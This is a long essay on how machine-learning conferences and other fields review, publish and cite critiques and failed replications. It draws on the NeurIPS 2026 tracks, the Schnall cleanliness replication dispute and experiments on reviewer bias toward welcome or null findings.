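In the *main track* of a conference such as NeurIPS, a critique goes through the same anonymous review as any other paper, so the rules require as much scrutiny of it as of the result it attacks. The process has no step for telling the original authors, although one of them may happen to be a reviewer. If a critic contacts them first and the two sides argue in a public thread on GitHub, a website for sharing code, citing the thread as evidence could reveal the critic's name to the reviewers. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore think that double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities, may not be realistic for critiques. *eLife*'s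 request for the emails would cause the same problem.

*Public comments at ICLR* involve the original authors most directly. Researchers can comment on a paper while it is under review, and the paper's authors can read and answer the comment, but no independent expert has to verify it. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that few people see such comments and that the comments carry too little weight to amend the scientific record.

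*TMLR* reviews critiques before publishing them and invites reproducibility studies. Under that policy, a critic who submits there gives up the publicity of a big conference but shouldn't have to persuade reviewers that repeating old work suits the venue. Individual reviewers can still be indifferent, as one critic found.

If a critique is posted as a preprint, nobody has to review it or warn the original authors, who may first learn of it from social media. Even so, Rodgers, a journal editor, thought a preprint would often be the most efficient way to make concerns about a paper public.

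None of these routes reliably gets the attacked paper corrected. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that could remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no way for authors or trusted outsiders to attach a correction to it. Only the authors can withdraw a paper, and they rarely do. A reader who downloads the attacked paper may never learn that a thoroughly reviewed critique exists.

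The rules in machine learning don't generally favour critiques over other papers. A critique and a new method get the same review in the main track and none as preprints. If critiques are checked less before publication, the likelier reasons are that critics more often choose unreviewed routes or that reviewers treat critiques differently, and the written rules don't show whether either happens.

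### The 2026 reproducibility track

In 2026 NeurIPS made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, previously a separate venue, an official track of the conference on an experimental basis. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a study can enter only after TMLR's reviewers have accepted it and it has earned the journal's reproducibility certification. The track's organisers then carry out a "light compatibility review", mainly to check that the paper fits the track and to decide whether it deserves a talk or a poster, so the substantive review is TMLR's. NeurIPS strongly recommends that authors share their code but does not require it, and the call includes no step for contacting the original authors.

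The track is open to confirmations and partial replications as well as failed replications. A replicator who finds that an apparent failure was their own mistake can therefore still publish the confirmation. This rule may make critiques more reliable before any reviewer sees them, provided that reviewers value confirmations.

Many critiques fall outside the track's scope. It accepts only studies of papers that leading conferences and journals published in 2025 or later. The Doc2Vec paper and the paper with the inexact best-of-n formula are too old. Reproducibility must also be the central focus, which would exclude a purely conceptual argument such as Carlini's objection to InstaHide.

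For 2026, NeurIPS renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track "Evaluations and Datasets" and widened its scope to include critiques of evaluation methods, negative results, and attempts to reproduce earlier evaluations. Submissions do not have to outperform existing work. Someone who finds that a popular benchmark rewards memorisation could submit there, on the same review timetable as the main track, but a paper reporting an error in a theorem would still have to go to the main track or a journal.

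### The proposal for a refutations track

In a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS position paper track, Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. They rejected the name "Reproducibility" because a paper's conclusions can be misleading even if its experiments reproduce perfectly, as critics said of the model-collapse predictions.

Reviewers in the new track would judge critiques on four criteria. A critique would have to be rigorous, with proofs, experiments or re-analyses that reviewers can assess independently. It would have to be substantive, addressing a central claim or method rather than a minor detail or a missing citation. It would have to be constructive, which rules out personal attacks on the original authors. Reviewers would also consider its significance, which depends on how influential the attacked work is and how much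 the critique changes what the field believes.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a separate track for critiques, with procedures that the main track lacks. Reviewers might check that the original authors know about the objections and have had a proper chance to respond. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it attacks, as journals do with corrections. NeurIPS created a separate track for datasets in 2021, partly because the main track's criteria suited them poorly, and Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the same is true of critiques.

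They take seriously the objection that refutations may themselves be flawed, citing researchers who attacked a defence for image classifiers but later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. They propose setting strict standards, perhaps allowing several rounds of discussion between critics and reviewers, and inviting the original authors to take part "in a unique capacity". They don't specify whether the original authors would vote on the critique, comment on it or only publish a reply.

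The timetable weakens this answer. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that conference review lets bad papers through partly because reviewers have only a few weeks, and proving a deep flaw usually takes much longer. Yet they expect the refutations track to fit into the conferences' existing timelines and review processes. A critic could spend a year on a refutation, but reviewers would still have only a few weeks to check it. More rounds of discussion would help only if the conference allowed time for them.

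A drawback of the significance criterion is that it gives critics a reason to choose influential targets and claim to have overturned them. The theory of multiple critics suggests that wrong refutations are most likely to accumulate around such targets. Someone who investigates a famous result and finds that it holds up would have nothing to submit to a refutations track, though the paper would suit the reproducibility track. Organizers of a refutations track could reduce the problem by asking critics to reproduce the attacked number before disputing its meaning.

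The two NeurIPS 2026 tracks cover parts of this proposal, but neither is the track Schaeffer and colleagues asked for. One accepts only reproducibility studies, and the other accepts only work on evaluations and datasets. Neither track's announcement gives the original authors a special role.

### Reviewing the plan but not the result

Psychologists argued over many of these questions in 2014. In 2008, the social psychologist Simone Schnall and two colleagues had reported that people who feel clean judge moral wrongs less severely. In one experiment, participants unscrambled sentences containing words such as "pure" before rating how wrong various acts were. In the other, participants watched a disgusting film clip and some then washed their hands. The experiments had only 83 participants in total, but the effects were large, at 0.61 and 0.85 standard deviations.

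The journal *Social Psychology* then devoted a special issue to replications. Its guest editors, Brian Nosek and Daniël Lakens, asked outside experts, including the original authors, to review each plan before anyone collected data. If the plan passed, the journal would publish the study whatever the result, which removes the incentive to favor one result over another. But only the editors checked the finished papers. David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan followed an approved plan with about four times as many participants as Schnall's team and found no effect of cleanliness in either experiment.

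Schnall had supplied her materials and reviewed the plan. When the replicators told her about the failure, she offered to analyse their data within two weeks, but they had already submitted the manuscript. She later found what she considered a serious flaw. The guest editors refused to have the paper changed or to let her publish a response, and suggested that she write a blog post. The editor-in-chief overruled them and let all the original authors publish commentaries. The replicators could then reply, and nobody outside the journal reviewed those replies either.

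The supposed flaw was a ceiling effect. If many participants give an act the worst possible rating, the scale cannot show whether some of them condemn it more strongly than others. *Clean Data* reported that 28% of the ratings in the comparison groups of Schnall's own experiments were at the top of the scale, against 38% and 44% in the two replications. Schnall argued that a reviewer would probably have noticed the high averages and asked about them. She made the general complaint more sharply in a later post, writing that replications were "held to a much lower standard than the very findings they end up challenging."

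In *Hunting for Artifacts*, the replicators replied that Schnall had raised no objection to the measures when she reviewed the plan. They saw her commentary as an example of the dangers of criticising a replication once the results are known, and argued that reviewers should judge the design because a well-designed study is informative whatever it finds. They also tested her explanation. Women gave harsher ratings than men in both replications, by 0.41 and 0.69 standard deviations, so the scales could still register differences somewhat smaller than the effects she had reported. Cleanliness still made no significant difference when they removed everyone who had given the most extreme rating, or in a new online study of 736 students, where the estimated effect was −0.05 standard deviations (95% interval −0.19 to 0.10).

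Schnall rejected both new analyses. She objected that removing the extreme ratings discarded about 40% of the data, including the part where she would have expected the effect to appear, and that the online study could not control whether participants were concentrating or sitting in a dirty room. These objections have some merit, but they don't explain why the scales detected the difference between men and women.

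Outsiders joined the dispute because the data were public. Yarkoni (2014), in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*, disputed Schnall's main claim. On the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn showed his analysis to both sides before posting it, and published Schnall's objection that his statistical model rested on assumptions. By her own account, every blog that examined the data decided she was wrong. In a talk that November, *Moral Intuitions, Replication, and the Scientific Study of Human Nature*, Schnall (2014) replied that the bloggers had examined her claim without assessing the quality of the replication. She thought a failed replication should face a higher standard than an original finding, because it is harder to establish that an effect is absent than that it is present.

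Gelman (2014), in *Replication controversies*, was unsettled by an implication of Schnall's position, that a finding deserves trust once it has passed peer review. He had no objection to withholding judgment until then. But he thought her earlier writing gave published studies the benefit of the doubt, as if critics needed to make some special effort to overturn them.

Gelman's point rebuts the claim that the original study deserved more trust, but not Schnall's complaint about procedure. If peer review is a weak filter, that is as much a reason to distrust a replication whose results no outsider reviewed as it is to distrust her 2008 paper. Schnall was right that the journal required less checking of the replicators' results than journals normally require for an original paper, but it required more checking of their plan. In ordinary peer review, experts see the results but rarely see a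 plan that the researchers fixed in advance, so they can't tell how many other analyses the researchers tried.

The special issue also applied the same rules to successful replications, so it favoured replications in general rather than refutations in particular. A journal that reviews plans in advance can still review the results, and Schnall noted that no other journal had used the format without doing so. This second review can check for mistakes and unexpected data without letting anyone reject a study for its conclusion. Replicators could also agree beforehand on what would make a result uninformative, such as more than a set share of ratings falling at the top of the scale.

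### Original authors as reviewers

Schnall wanted original authors to see the results of a replication before publication, and there is a good argument for that. They know which details of their work matter, including some they forgot to write down, so they may be the only people who would quickly spot a badly chosen setting. If they can't spot it until after publication, they have to persuade readers who have already accepted the false refutation.

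Original authors also have a lot to lose. Schnall reported that an interviewer for a large grant had asked whether her work was unreliable, and that a reviewer of a later manuscript had cited the failed replication as evidence against her methods. Authors in that position will look hard for faults in a critique, which is useful, but they may also see faults that aren't there. Hardwicke and colleagues advise journals to recognise that original authors can give useful feedback but "cannot be considered neutral".

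An editor can use the original authors' expertise without giving them a vote. In the earlier invented example, critics produced 240 right refutations and 70 wrong ones. If the original authors object to all 310, the editor can't use the objections alone to tell which refutations are wrong, and if the authors had a veto, they would block every one. But suppose they have to name a specific fault each time, and an independent reviewer checks it. If this exposes 42 of the wrong refutations and stops none of the right ones, 240 of the remaining 268 are right, or 90%, compared with 77% before. The gain depends on both the original authors' knowledge and the reviewer actually checking their objections.

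The ecology journals come close to this arrangement. They add the original author's review to two others, let the critic read it, and require the author to sign it if they want to reply in print. The *Critical Finance Review* gives original authors a similar role when it lets them write to the referees. By contrast, an original author who happens to review a critique for a machine-learning conference does so anonymously, and their score counts like any other reviewer's. The critic can't tell whether a hostile review comes from a disinterested expert or from the original author.

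Early notice also gives the original authors a chance to stall, or to pressure a junior critic who hopes to work in the same field. *eLife*'s 14-day limit addresses stalling, though it may be too short for a machine-learning team that must retrain a large model to tell whether the critic is right. Pressure is harder to prevent, because a critic who must write to the original authors before submitting can't remain anonymous to them. A conference could avoid this by forwarding the critique without the critic's name and asking the original authors for signed comments that the reviewers must address.

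## Experiments: whether reviewers are easier on findings that fit their doubts

Reviewers who already doubt a result may check a critique of it less carefully. Psychologists call the general tendency to favour evidence for one's own beliefs *confirmation bias*. One common explanation is that people accept evidence at face value when it fits their beliefs and look for faults when it doesn't.

Several experiments have tested this on scientists, almost all of them outside machine learning. Most measured how highly readers rated a study, not how carefully they checked it. A few also counted the errors that reviewers reported, which is the closest they come to measuring scrutiny directly.

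### When a finding agrees with the reviewer

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney sent a short manuscript to 75 psychologists who had reviewed for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, and got 67 reviews back. The journal championed behaviour modification, which uses rewards to change what people do. Critics of the approach were arguing that children who get rewards for an activity lose interest in it once the rewards stop. The manuscript described an invented experiment on that question, in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. In one version the results supported behaviour modification. In another, with the same introduction and methods, Mahoney swapped the data and labels of two groups so that the results supported the critics.

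On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the methods 4.2 on average when they liked the results and 2.4 when they didn't. Their recommendations averaged 3.2 and 1.8, respectively, on a scale where 2 meant major revisions and 4 meant minor ones.

The study also tested scrutiny by accident, because Mahoney had overlooked a typing error in the methods section. It described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results table listed 12 children. The problem was pointed out by 25% of the reviewers who read welcome results and 71% of those who read unwelcome ones.

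These percentages amount to 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14. If one more of the 12 had mentioned the mistake, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Other groups in the same experiment showed the reverse of what confirmation bias predicts. They received ambiguous data, with a discussion section that interpreted the data either for or against behaviour modification. Of those who read the favourable interpretation, 54% reported the mistake, compared with 29% of those who read the unfavourable one.

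Another group saw no results and can serve as a rough baseline. Of these reviewers, 36% reported the mistake, even though they had no results table to alert them. That is closer to the 25% among reviewers who saw welcome results than to the 71% among those who saw unwelcome ones, so unwelcome results may have made reviewers more careful than usual, rather than welcome results making them careless. If machine-learning reviewers behave the same way, those who doubt an attacked result check its critique about as carefully as usual, and those who believe the result check the critique more carefully.

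Mahoney guessed his reviewers' beliefs from the journal they worked for. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, instead recruited scientists from opposite sides of a controversy. The blogger ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, reports that Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom 38% replied, and 131 sceptics, of whom 30% replied. Those who replied judged an invented experiment that found evidence of telepathy in some versions and not in others. Koehler also varied the quality of the design, including the method of randomisation and the separation between the "sender" and the "receiver".

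Both camps gave higher ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their beliefs, and this preference was slightly stronger among the sceptics (p < 0.10). A sceptic reading a failed telepathy experiment is in much the same position as a machine-learning reviewer reading a failed replication of a method they never trusted. But only about 39 sceptics replied, which leaves roughly ten for each version of the report. In their written comments, they also criticised the well-designed experiments less than the badly designed ones, so they were still noticing quality. In a separate experiment on science graduate students, Koehler found that the preference for findings they agreed with depended on how strongly the students held their beliefs.

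*Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (Hergovich, Schott and Burger, 2010) reports an experiment with a much larger sample of 711 psychologists. Each read an abstract of a study that tried to predict 40 behaviours, such as drinking alcohol or going to parties, from either astrology or the "Big Five", a standard set of personality traits. The main astrological factors predicted 15 behaviours in the successful astrology studies and two, the number expected by chance, in the unsuccessful ones. The psychologists tended to rate the astrology research more highly when it failed to support astrology.

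One of the abstracts debunking astrology contains an error that a careful reviewer could catch. It reports a correlation of 0.29 among 27 students as statistically significant, but in a group that small a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant. It also concludes from such a small sample that further research would not be fruitful. Hergovich and colleagues asked for ratings and didn't count objections, so their experiment can't show whether disbelievers in astrology overlooked these problems.

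A reviewer might distrust a new training method because similar methods have failed, or because a rival group invented it. *Of preferences and priors*, a set of four experiments with 4,010 political partisans, separates these two sources of doubt. Some participants judged the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its results, which gave the experimenters an impartial benchmark. *Of preferences and priors* reports that, relative to this benchmark, what people wanted to be true and what they already believed each independently biased their judgments. The participants weren't reviewers, and politics probably arouses stronger feelings than most machine-learning papers do. Still, a reviewer who has good reasons to expect a critique to be right may also be biased by wanting it to be right.

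Agreement may also affect whether a critique seems worth publishing. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading about it. Those who had predicted correctly rated the methods more favourably and found the results more obvious, yet also more important and interesting. This is some evidence against the complaint by Schaeffer and colleagues that reviewers dismiss critiques as uninteresting, at least when the reviewer shares the critic's doubts. But a reviewer who thinks a claim was never credible may see no point in refuting it. One of Mahoney's reviewers made such an objection to a manuscript defending rewards against the critics' hypothesis, writing that "disproving insubstantial theoretical hypotheses is generally not considered an adequate rationale for publication."

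### When a finding is null

A failed replication usually reports that an effect is absent or too small to detect, and reviewers have a separate prejudice against such findings. Emerson and colleagues tested for this prejudice with two versions of a manuscript about an invented medical trial, which compared two antibiotic regimens for surgery patients. In one version, one regimen prevented infections better, while in the other, neither was clearly better. According to EASE's summary, *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals each read one version.

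About 97% of the reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, and 80% recommended the null one. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version (8.24 against 7.53), although the wording was identical in both. The difference in recommendations came mostly from one journal. Science News' *Journal bias*, a report of the team's conference talk, gives approval rates of 98% and 71% at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*. The rates at the other journal were 97% and 90%, a gap that could be due to chance.

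The team had planted the same five errors in both versions. Reviewers reported an average of 0.85 errors in the null version and 0.41 in the positive version, so by this measure the null finding received about twice as much scrutiny. Reviewers still missed or ignored 83% of the errors in the null version and 92% in the positive version. They had agreed to take part after being warned that a test manuscript might arrive that year, so unsuspecting reviewers might have caught fewer errors.

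These counts, like Mahoney's, cover only the errors that reviewers wrote down. A reviewer who likes a paper may notice a small mistake and not mention it, while one who wants to reject it has a reason to list every fault. Some of the difference could reflect what reviewers chose to report, not how closely they read. The practical result for a critique's author is similar, because an editor can act only on the errors that reviewers mention.

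How many errors reviewers report can also depend on things unrelated to the findings. Science News describes an older Scandinavian experiment in which reviewers received a paper either in English or in their own language. Those who received the English version rated the paper more highly and missed more of its planted errors.

Not every field shows a strong preference for positive findings. Elson, Huff and Utz submitted dummy abstracts to a psychology conference and found a preference for significant results, but according to Discover, earlier experiments of this type had generally found larger effects.

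Economists show the preference too. In *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2024), about 500 economists each judged four hypothetical studies based on real ones. They rated studies with null results as less publishable, less important and lower in quality than studies with large, significant effects, even when everything else was the same. They also thought the null results were less precisely estimated, although the precision was identical, and a preference for exciting papers can't excuse that misreading. Experience didn't seem to help, since the penalty was about as large among journal editors as among PhD students. The researchers report in a VoxEU column that roughly one in eight of their economists was an associate editor.

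### Shared doubt against the null-result penalty

These two groups of experiments are compatible because they varied different things. Reviewers may go easy on findings they agree with, which helps a critic when they already doubt the attacked result, and may also mark down null findings, which hurts a critic with a failed replication. Mahoney's unwelcome version reported a clear effect in the unwelcome direction, not a null result. Emerson's team chose a medical question that was still open, so reviewers had less reason to favour one answer.

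Both influences may affect how a machine-learning critique is reviewed, depending on who reviews it and what evidence it contains. The table shows what we would expect if these findings carried over to machine learning, but no experiment has tested directly whether they do.

| Reviewer's view of the attacked result | Critique reports a null finding, such as no gain over an older method | Critique reports a positive finding, such as an attack that breaks a defence |
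|---|---|---|
| Believes it | Most scrutiny, because the finding is both unwelcome and null | More scrutiny, because the finding is unwelcome |
| Doubts it | Unclear, because the two biases oppose each other | Least scrutiny, because the finding is welcome and not null |

In the astrology and telepathy experiments, disbelievers preferred the study that found nothing, so strong doubt can outweigh any penalty for a null result. But few machine-learning reviewers doubt a published method as firmly as psychologists doubt astrology, and milder doubt might not outweigh the penalty.

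Part of the null-result penalty may be a reaction to surprise. Chopra and colleagues found that the penalty was larger when experts had predicted a large effect, which made the null result more surprising. If so, a reviewer who expected a method to fail should penalise a failed replication less. It is hard to say whether the penalty would vanish or turn into a bonus, because the economists in the experiment judged ordinary studies, not attacks on particular papers.

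The case in the table with the least expected scrutiny best supports the worry about critiques. Light scrutiny does little harm when the critique is a checkable counterexample. It is riskier when the critique is an experiment that claims to break a defence or expose a shortcut, because the conclusion may depend on code that nobody else has run. Such an experiment also has the appeal of a positive discovery, and a reviewer who never trusted the defence will be glad to read it.

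### What readers believe after the original authors respond

Once a critique is public, readers often look to the original authors for guidance. In *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, Eriksson and Simpson (2013) asked 96 Americans recruited online to imagine a remarkable finding in a prestigious journal, followed by a report that contradicted it. When the report appeared in a low-ranked online journal and the original authors were silent, participants put the chance that the finding was right at 79%. The figure was 42% when the original authors admitted that the report was correct. When the prestigious journal published the report, the figures were 50% if the original authors were silent and 16% if they admitted it was correct. A second experiment, with 182 people and no explicit references to prestige, produced the same general pattern.

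So these readers didn't automatically side with the critic. The scenarios described no evidence, so, as one might expect, readers judged the critique by where it appeared and what the original authors said. Someone who relies on such signals will underrate a sound critique on an obscure website and overrate a poor one in a famous journal.

A third experiment supplied some evidence. In it, 73 people with at least a master's degree in a social science judged a real study, which found that Americans greatly underestimate their country's wealth inequality. Participants first rated the finding 74% likely to be valid. News of a critique in the same prestigious journal lowered this by 21 points on average, compared with 9 points for a critique in a lower-ranked journal. After participants read summaries of both studies' methods and results, their belief fell by a further 11 points when the critique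 was in the prestigious journal and 14 when it was in the lower-ranked one. At that stage the journal made no detectable difference.

Eriksson and Simpson had written the critique themselves and treated the original finding as invalid. The original authors disagreed and had published a reply, but participants read only about the original study and the critique. The experiment therefore shows how far educated readers will follow a critique before they hear the other side, but not whether they were wrong to follow it. None of the three experiments included original authors who fought back, though Eriksson and Simpson say that authors usually do.

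Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, tested how a researcher's response to a failed replication affects their reputation. They asked 4,786 American adults to judge an unnamed "Researcher X", whose published finding had failed to replicate. Respondents thought less of X's ability and ethics after the failure, particularly if X criticised the replication. Their opinion of X rose above its starting point if X accepted that the finding might be wrong, or ran a follow-up study to explain the difference. A survey of 313 psychology researchers gave similar results.

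Respondents who were told about the follow-up study, but not its results, rated the original finding as slightly more likely to be true than they had before the failed replication. Original authors can apparently neutralise a failed replication, at least for a while, by announcing that they are looking into it. However, respondents knew nothing else about the dispute, and in a real one they could ask whether the follow-up ever appeared.

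Both papers measure trust rather than checking. They suggest that readers discount a critique as readily as they accept it, depending on the cues, so the four reasons for expecting light review don't necessarily mean that readers believe critiques too much. Ebersole and colleagues also note that they didn't study how a replication affects the replicators' reputations, so it remains unclear whether critics gain or lose standing, which influences how carefully they check their own work.

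### Whether critics seem cleverer

A critic might also benefit from a general impression that negative people are intelligent. The Dish (2014) recounts a 1980s experiment in which the psychologist Teresa Amabile showed 55 students excerpts from two *New York Times* book reviews. The same person had written both reviews. Amabile removed the name and edited each excerpt into a favourable and an unfavourable version. The students thought the negative reviewer was more intelligent and more competent, though less kind.

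If this carries over to science, reviewers might assume that people who write critiques are competent. But reviewers are critics too, and may want to look clever themselves. The abstract of Amabile's paper, quoted in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent than positive*, links the result to a tendency of intellectually insecure people to be negatively critical. A reviewer with that motive would find fault with any paper, including a critique, so critiques could receive more scrutiny or less.

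The experiment is weak evidence for either prediction. The students judged a stranger's prose about books, with no technical claims to verify, and 55 people is a small sample. According to the same abstract, earlier research with different methods had apparently found the opposite. It would be simple to repeat the experiment with machine-learning reviewers by giving them the same technical argument written as a critique and as a constructive extension, and asking how competent its author seemed.

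### Experiments at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers have run unusually large experiments on their own conferences, but mostly to answer other questions. For example, *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the first argument in a discussion among reviewers has too much influence on the rest. This matters for critiques because one doubter who speaks first could sway a whole panel, but the study didn't compare critiques with other papers.

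The best-known experiments test how consistent reviewers are. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions, about a tenth of the total, to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. In 2021 the organisers did the same with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%. Because the conference rejects most submissions, this means that in each year about half of the accepted papers would have been different if new reviewers had judged the submissions.

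These results measure noise in acceptance decisions and don't directly show whether reviewers are lenient towards critiques. Two committees might find the same errors in a paper but disagree about how much they matter, or both accept it because they missed the same bug. Because of this noise, individual stories about critiques prove little. A critic can't infer from a NeurIPS rejection that the reviewers were hostile, and original authors can't infer favouritism when a critique they consider wrong is accepted.

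Reviewers seem to underestimate how much they disagree. Mahoney asked his reviewers to predict how well their judgments would agree with those of other reviewers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they predicted 0.69 for their ratings of the methods and 0.72 for their recommendations. The actual figures were 0.03 and 0.30.

Because decisions vary so much, a comparison of acceptance rates would need a large sample. If conferences accepted 25% of ordinary papers and 30% of equally good critiques, a researcher would need about 1,250 papers of each type for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, reviewers might have favored critiques because they like controversy, not because they checked them less carefully.

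A more efficient test would plant known errors in AI results and in matched refutations, then give the same reviewers both kinds of paper. No experiment appears to have done this. One could take a paper that reports a new training method, write a critique of similar length and difficulty, and put equivalent mistakes in both, such as an unfair choice of settings or a test set that overlaps with the training data. Each reviewer would read a result on one topic and a refutation on another, so that they couldn't find the errors in one paper by reading its counterpart.

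If reviewers caught errors at the rates that Emerson's team found, about 45 reviews of each type would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference half as large would take about 180 of each. NeurIPS had more than 20,000 reviewers in 2025, which is more than enough. The demand on reviewers' time is a more serious problem, but the orthopaedic journals dealt with it by letting reviewers opt out in advance.

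In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers cling to their first scores. They showed some participants a flawed paper and then a corrected version, while others saw only the corrected version. An experiment on critiques could reverse this by having reviewers score either a critique or an ordinary paper with the same serious bug, then telling them about the bug. If reviewers lowered their scores less for the critique, that would suggest they had accepted its conclusion for reasons other than its evidence.

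The experimenters would also have to record beforehand what each reviewer thought of the attacked result. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether reviewers were lenient towards critiques in general or only towards those they already agreed with. They would have to include critiques with both null and positive findings too, because the penalty for null results could otherwise hide the leniency completely.

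## Publication records and surveys: what happens to critiques in aggregate

The experiments tested how reviewers treat invented manuscripts. Publication records cover real critiques, but only published ones. Before each was published, someone had to doubt a result, investigate it, write up the findings and persuade an editor. Any of these steps could produce a pattern that looks like leniency or hostility towards critiques. Most of the records come from economics and psychology, so they are indirect evidence about machine learning.

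### Which critiques get published

The *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, publishes critiques of its own papers as "comments". Comments made up more than 10% of its papers in the 1980s and into the 1990s, but the share has since fallen to 2–3%. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, asked everyone who had edited the journal since 1985 about the decline. All six replied, and none recalled an explicit change of policy.

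Several of their explanations concern what a critic stands to gain. Orley Ashenfelter thought universities give comments less credit than other papers in tenure decisions. Robert Moffitt noted that the original authors will almost surely reply to a negative comment, which can lead to months of argument. He suspected that many people would rather write a new paper that criticises the old one along the way. Ben Bernanke also guessed that some would-be comments now appear as regular papers, which a count of comments would miss. Pinelopi Goldberg suggested instead that published papers have become more thorough and leave fewer questions open.

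According to Esther Duflo, the AER publishes a comment if it overturns results in a very influential paper or contributes a new method, provided that it is correct as far as the editors can tell. This favours comments that overturn famous results, which fits the overturn bias that Galiani, Gertler and Romero reported in economics. But the AER appears to check such comments carefully. Under its policy, an author of the criticised article referees each comment alongside the other referees, and few ordinary papers have a referee with such a strong motive to find mistakes.

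The decline in comments doesn't show whether they became harder to publish, because the figures exclude comments that the journal rejected and those that nobody wrote. Published counts can also mislead about editors' preferences. Suppose economists attempt 100 replications, of which 40 fail and 60 succeed. Because they expect editors to find confirmations dull, they submit 30 of the failures but only 10 of the successes. If journals accept half of each, they publish 15 failures and 5 successes. Three quarters of the published replications are then failures, even though the editors had no preference for them.

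A tally of the reproducibility studies that TMLR certifies or that the new NeurIPS track accepts would be hard to interpret. A high share of failed replications could mean that reviewers prefer failures, that replicators picked doubtful papers, or that people whose replications succeeded didn't submit them. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to record replication attempts when they begin.

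Some critiques in machine learning never become papers. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new optimizer, an algorithm for training neural networks, had been compared with a badly tuned version of a standard one. The researcher said publicly that the field wouldn't value a publication about this, and documented the finding only on Twitter. No reviewer checked this critique, and a study of published critiques would miss it, so such studies probably make critiques look better checked than they are.

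### Whether reviewers relax for a surprising refutation

Editors who want critiques of famous papers may also be tempted to hold those critiques to a lower standard. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, suggest that reviewers do this for original findings that are likely to attract attention. They examined 80 papers from psychology journals, economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science* that three large projects had tried to replicate. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated.

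Experts who bet on the outcomes before the replications predicted the failures well. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that expert reviewers may have accepted the papers anyway because they accept less reliable results when the results are more interesting, but they acknowledge that their data can't test this. The citation gap also depends on which studies one counts. They note that when all the replication projects are pooled without adjusting for other differences, the correlation is slightly in the opposite direction.

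They call a paper "interesting" if it attracts attention and follow-up work. Most refutations don't qualify, because few people cite them. A refutation of a famous result might, and Duflo said the AER wants that kind. If reviewers do relax their standards for interesting findings, they could let through the most harmful false refutations, those of influential papers.

A reviewer who already distrusted the attacked result won't find its refutation very surprising, so the effects of surprise and doubt don't simply add up. A reviewer who trusted the result will be surprised, but may also find the refutation unwelcome, and the experiments suggest that reviewers look harder for faults in unwelcome findings. Experts foresaw many of the failures in these projects, so the failed replications probably surprised them less than the original findings had. In that case, a preference for surprising results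 would have helped the original papers more than their refutations.

### How often researchers cite critiques

Citations are the easiest thing to measure after a critique is published. Ankel-Peters and colleagues collected all 56 comments that the American Economic Review published between 2010 and 2020, which criticised 53 papers. They compared each comment's yearly citations with those of the original paper over the same period.

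Psychologists have studied replications in a similar way. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), von Hippel tracked citations to 98 articles from 2008 whose replications appeared in 2015. He compared the articles that failed to replicate with those that succeeded, which helps separate the effect of failure from the ordinary rise and fall of citations as a paper ages. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) studied a larger sample of 228 papers, all of which had failed to replicate. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also read how later authors cited some of the papers in their sample that had failed to replicate.

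An older study by Banobi, Branch and Hilborn covered seven prominent fisheries papers and the 24 rebuttals they provoked. All seven had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011). F1000's *Rebut this* (2011) reports that the original papers had 2,982 citations in total and the rebuttals had 323. Hilborn had a personal interest, because he wrote three of the ten rebuttals to a paper that projected the collapse of all fished species by 2048.

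| Critiques studied | Citations of the critique | Later citations of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 56 AER comments (Ankel-Peters and colleagues) | 14% as many per year as the original, on average | Higher than before the comment in 46 of 56 cases |
| Replications of 98 psychology articles (*Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*) | Under 3% of articles citing the original also cite the replication | 5–9% lower after a failure than after a success, not statistically significant |
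| Failed replications in three projects (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy) | 12% of later citations of the original acknowledge the failure | No significant change |
| Failed replications of 228 psychology papers (*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*) | — | 14% lower on average |
| 24 rebuttals of seven fisheries papers (F1000) | The originals average 17 times as many per year | — |

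In every study that counted, most authors who cited an original paper ignored the critique. The evidence is more mixed on whether a failed replication reduces citations of the original. According to the Good Science Project, a newsletter, the failure of replications to correct the record is "unfortunately a finding that replicates pretty well." The study of 228 papers is an exception. It found a decline that grew over time, so von Hippel may have had too few papers and years to detect a similar one. Even after a 14% fall in citations, an original paper would keep most of its influence.

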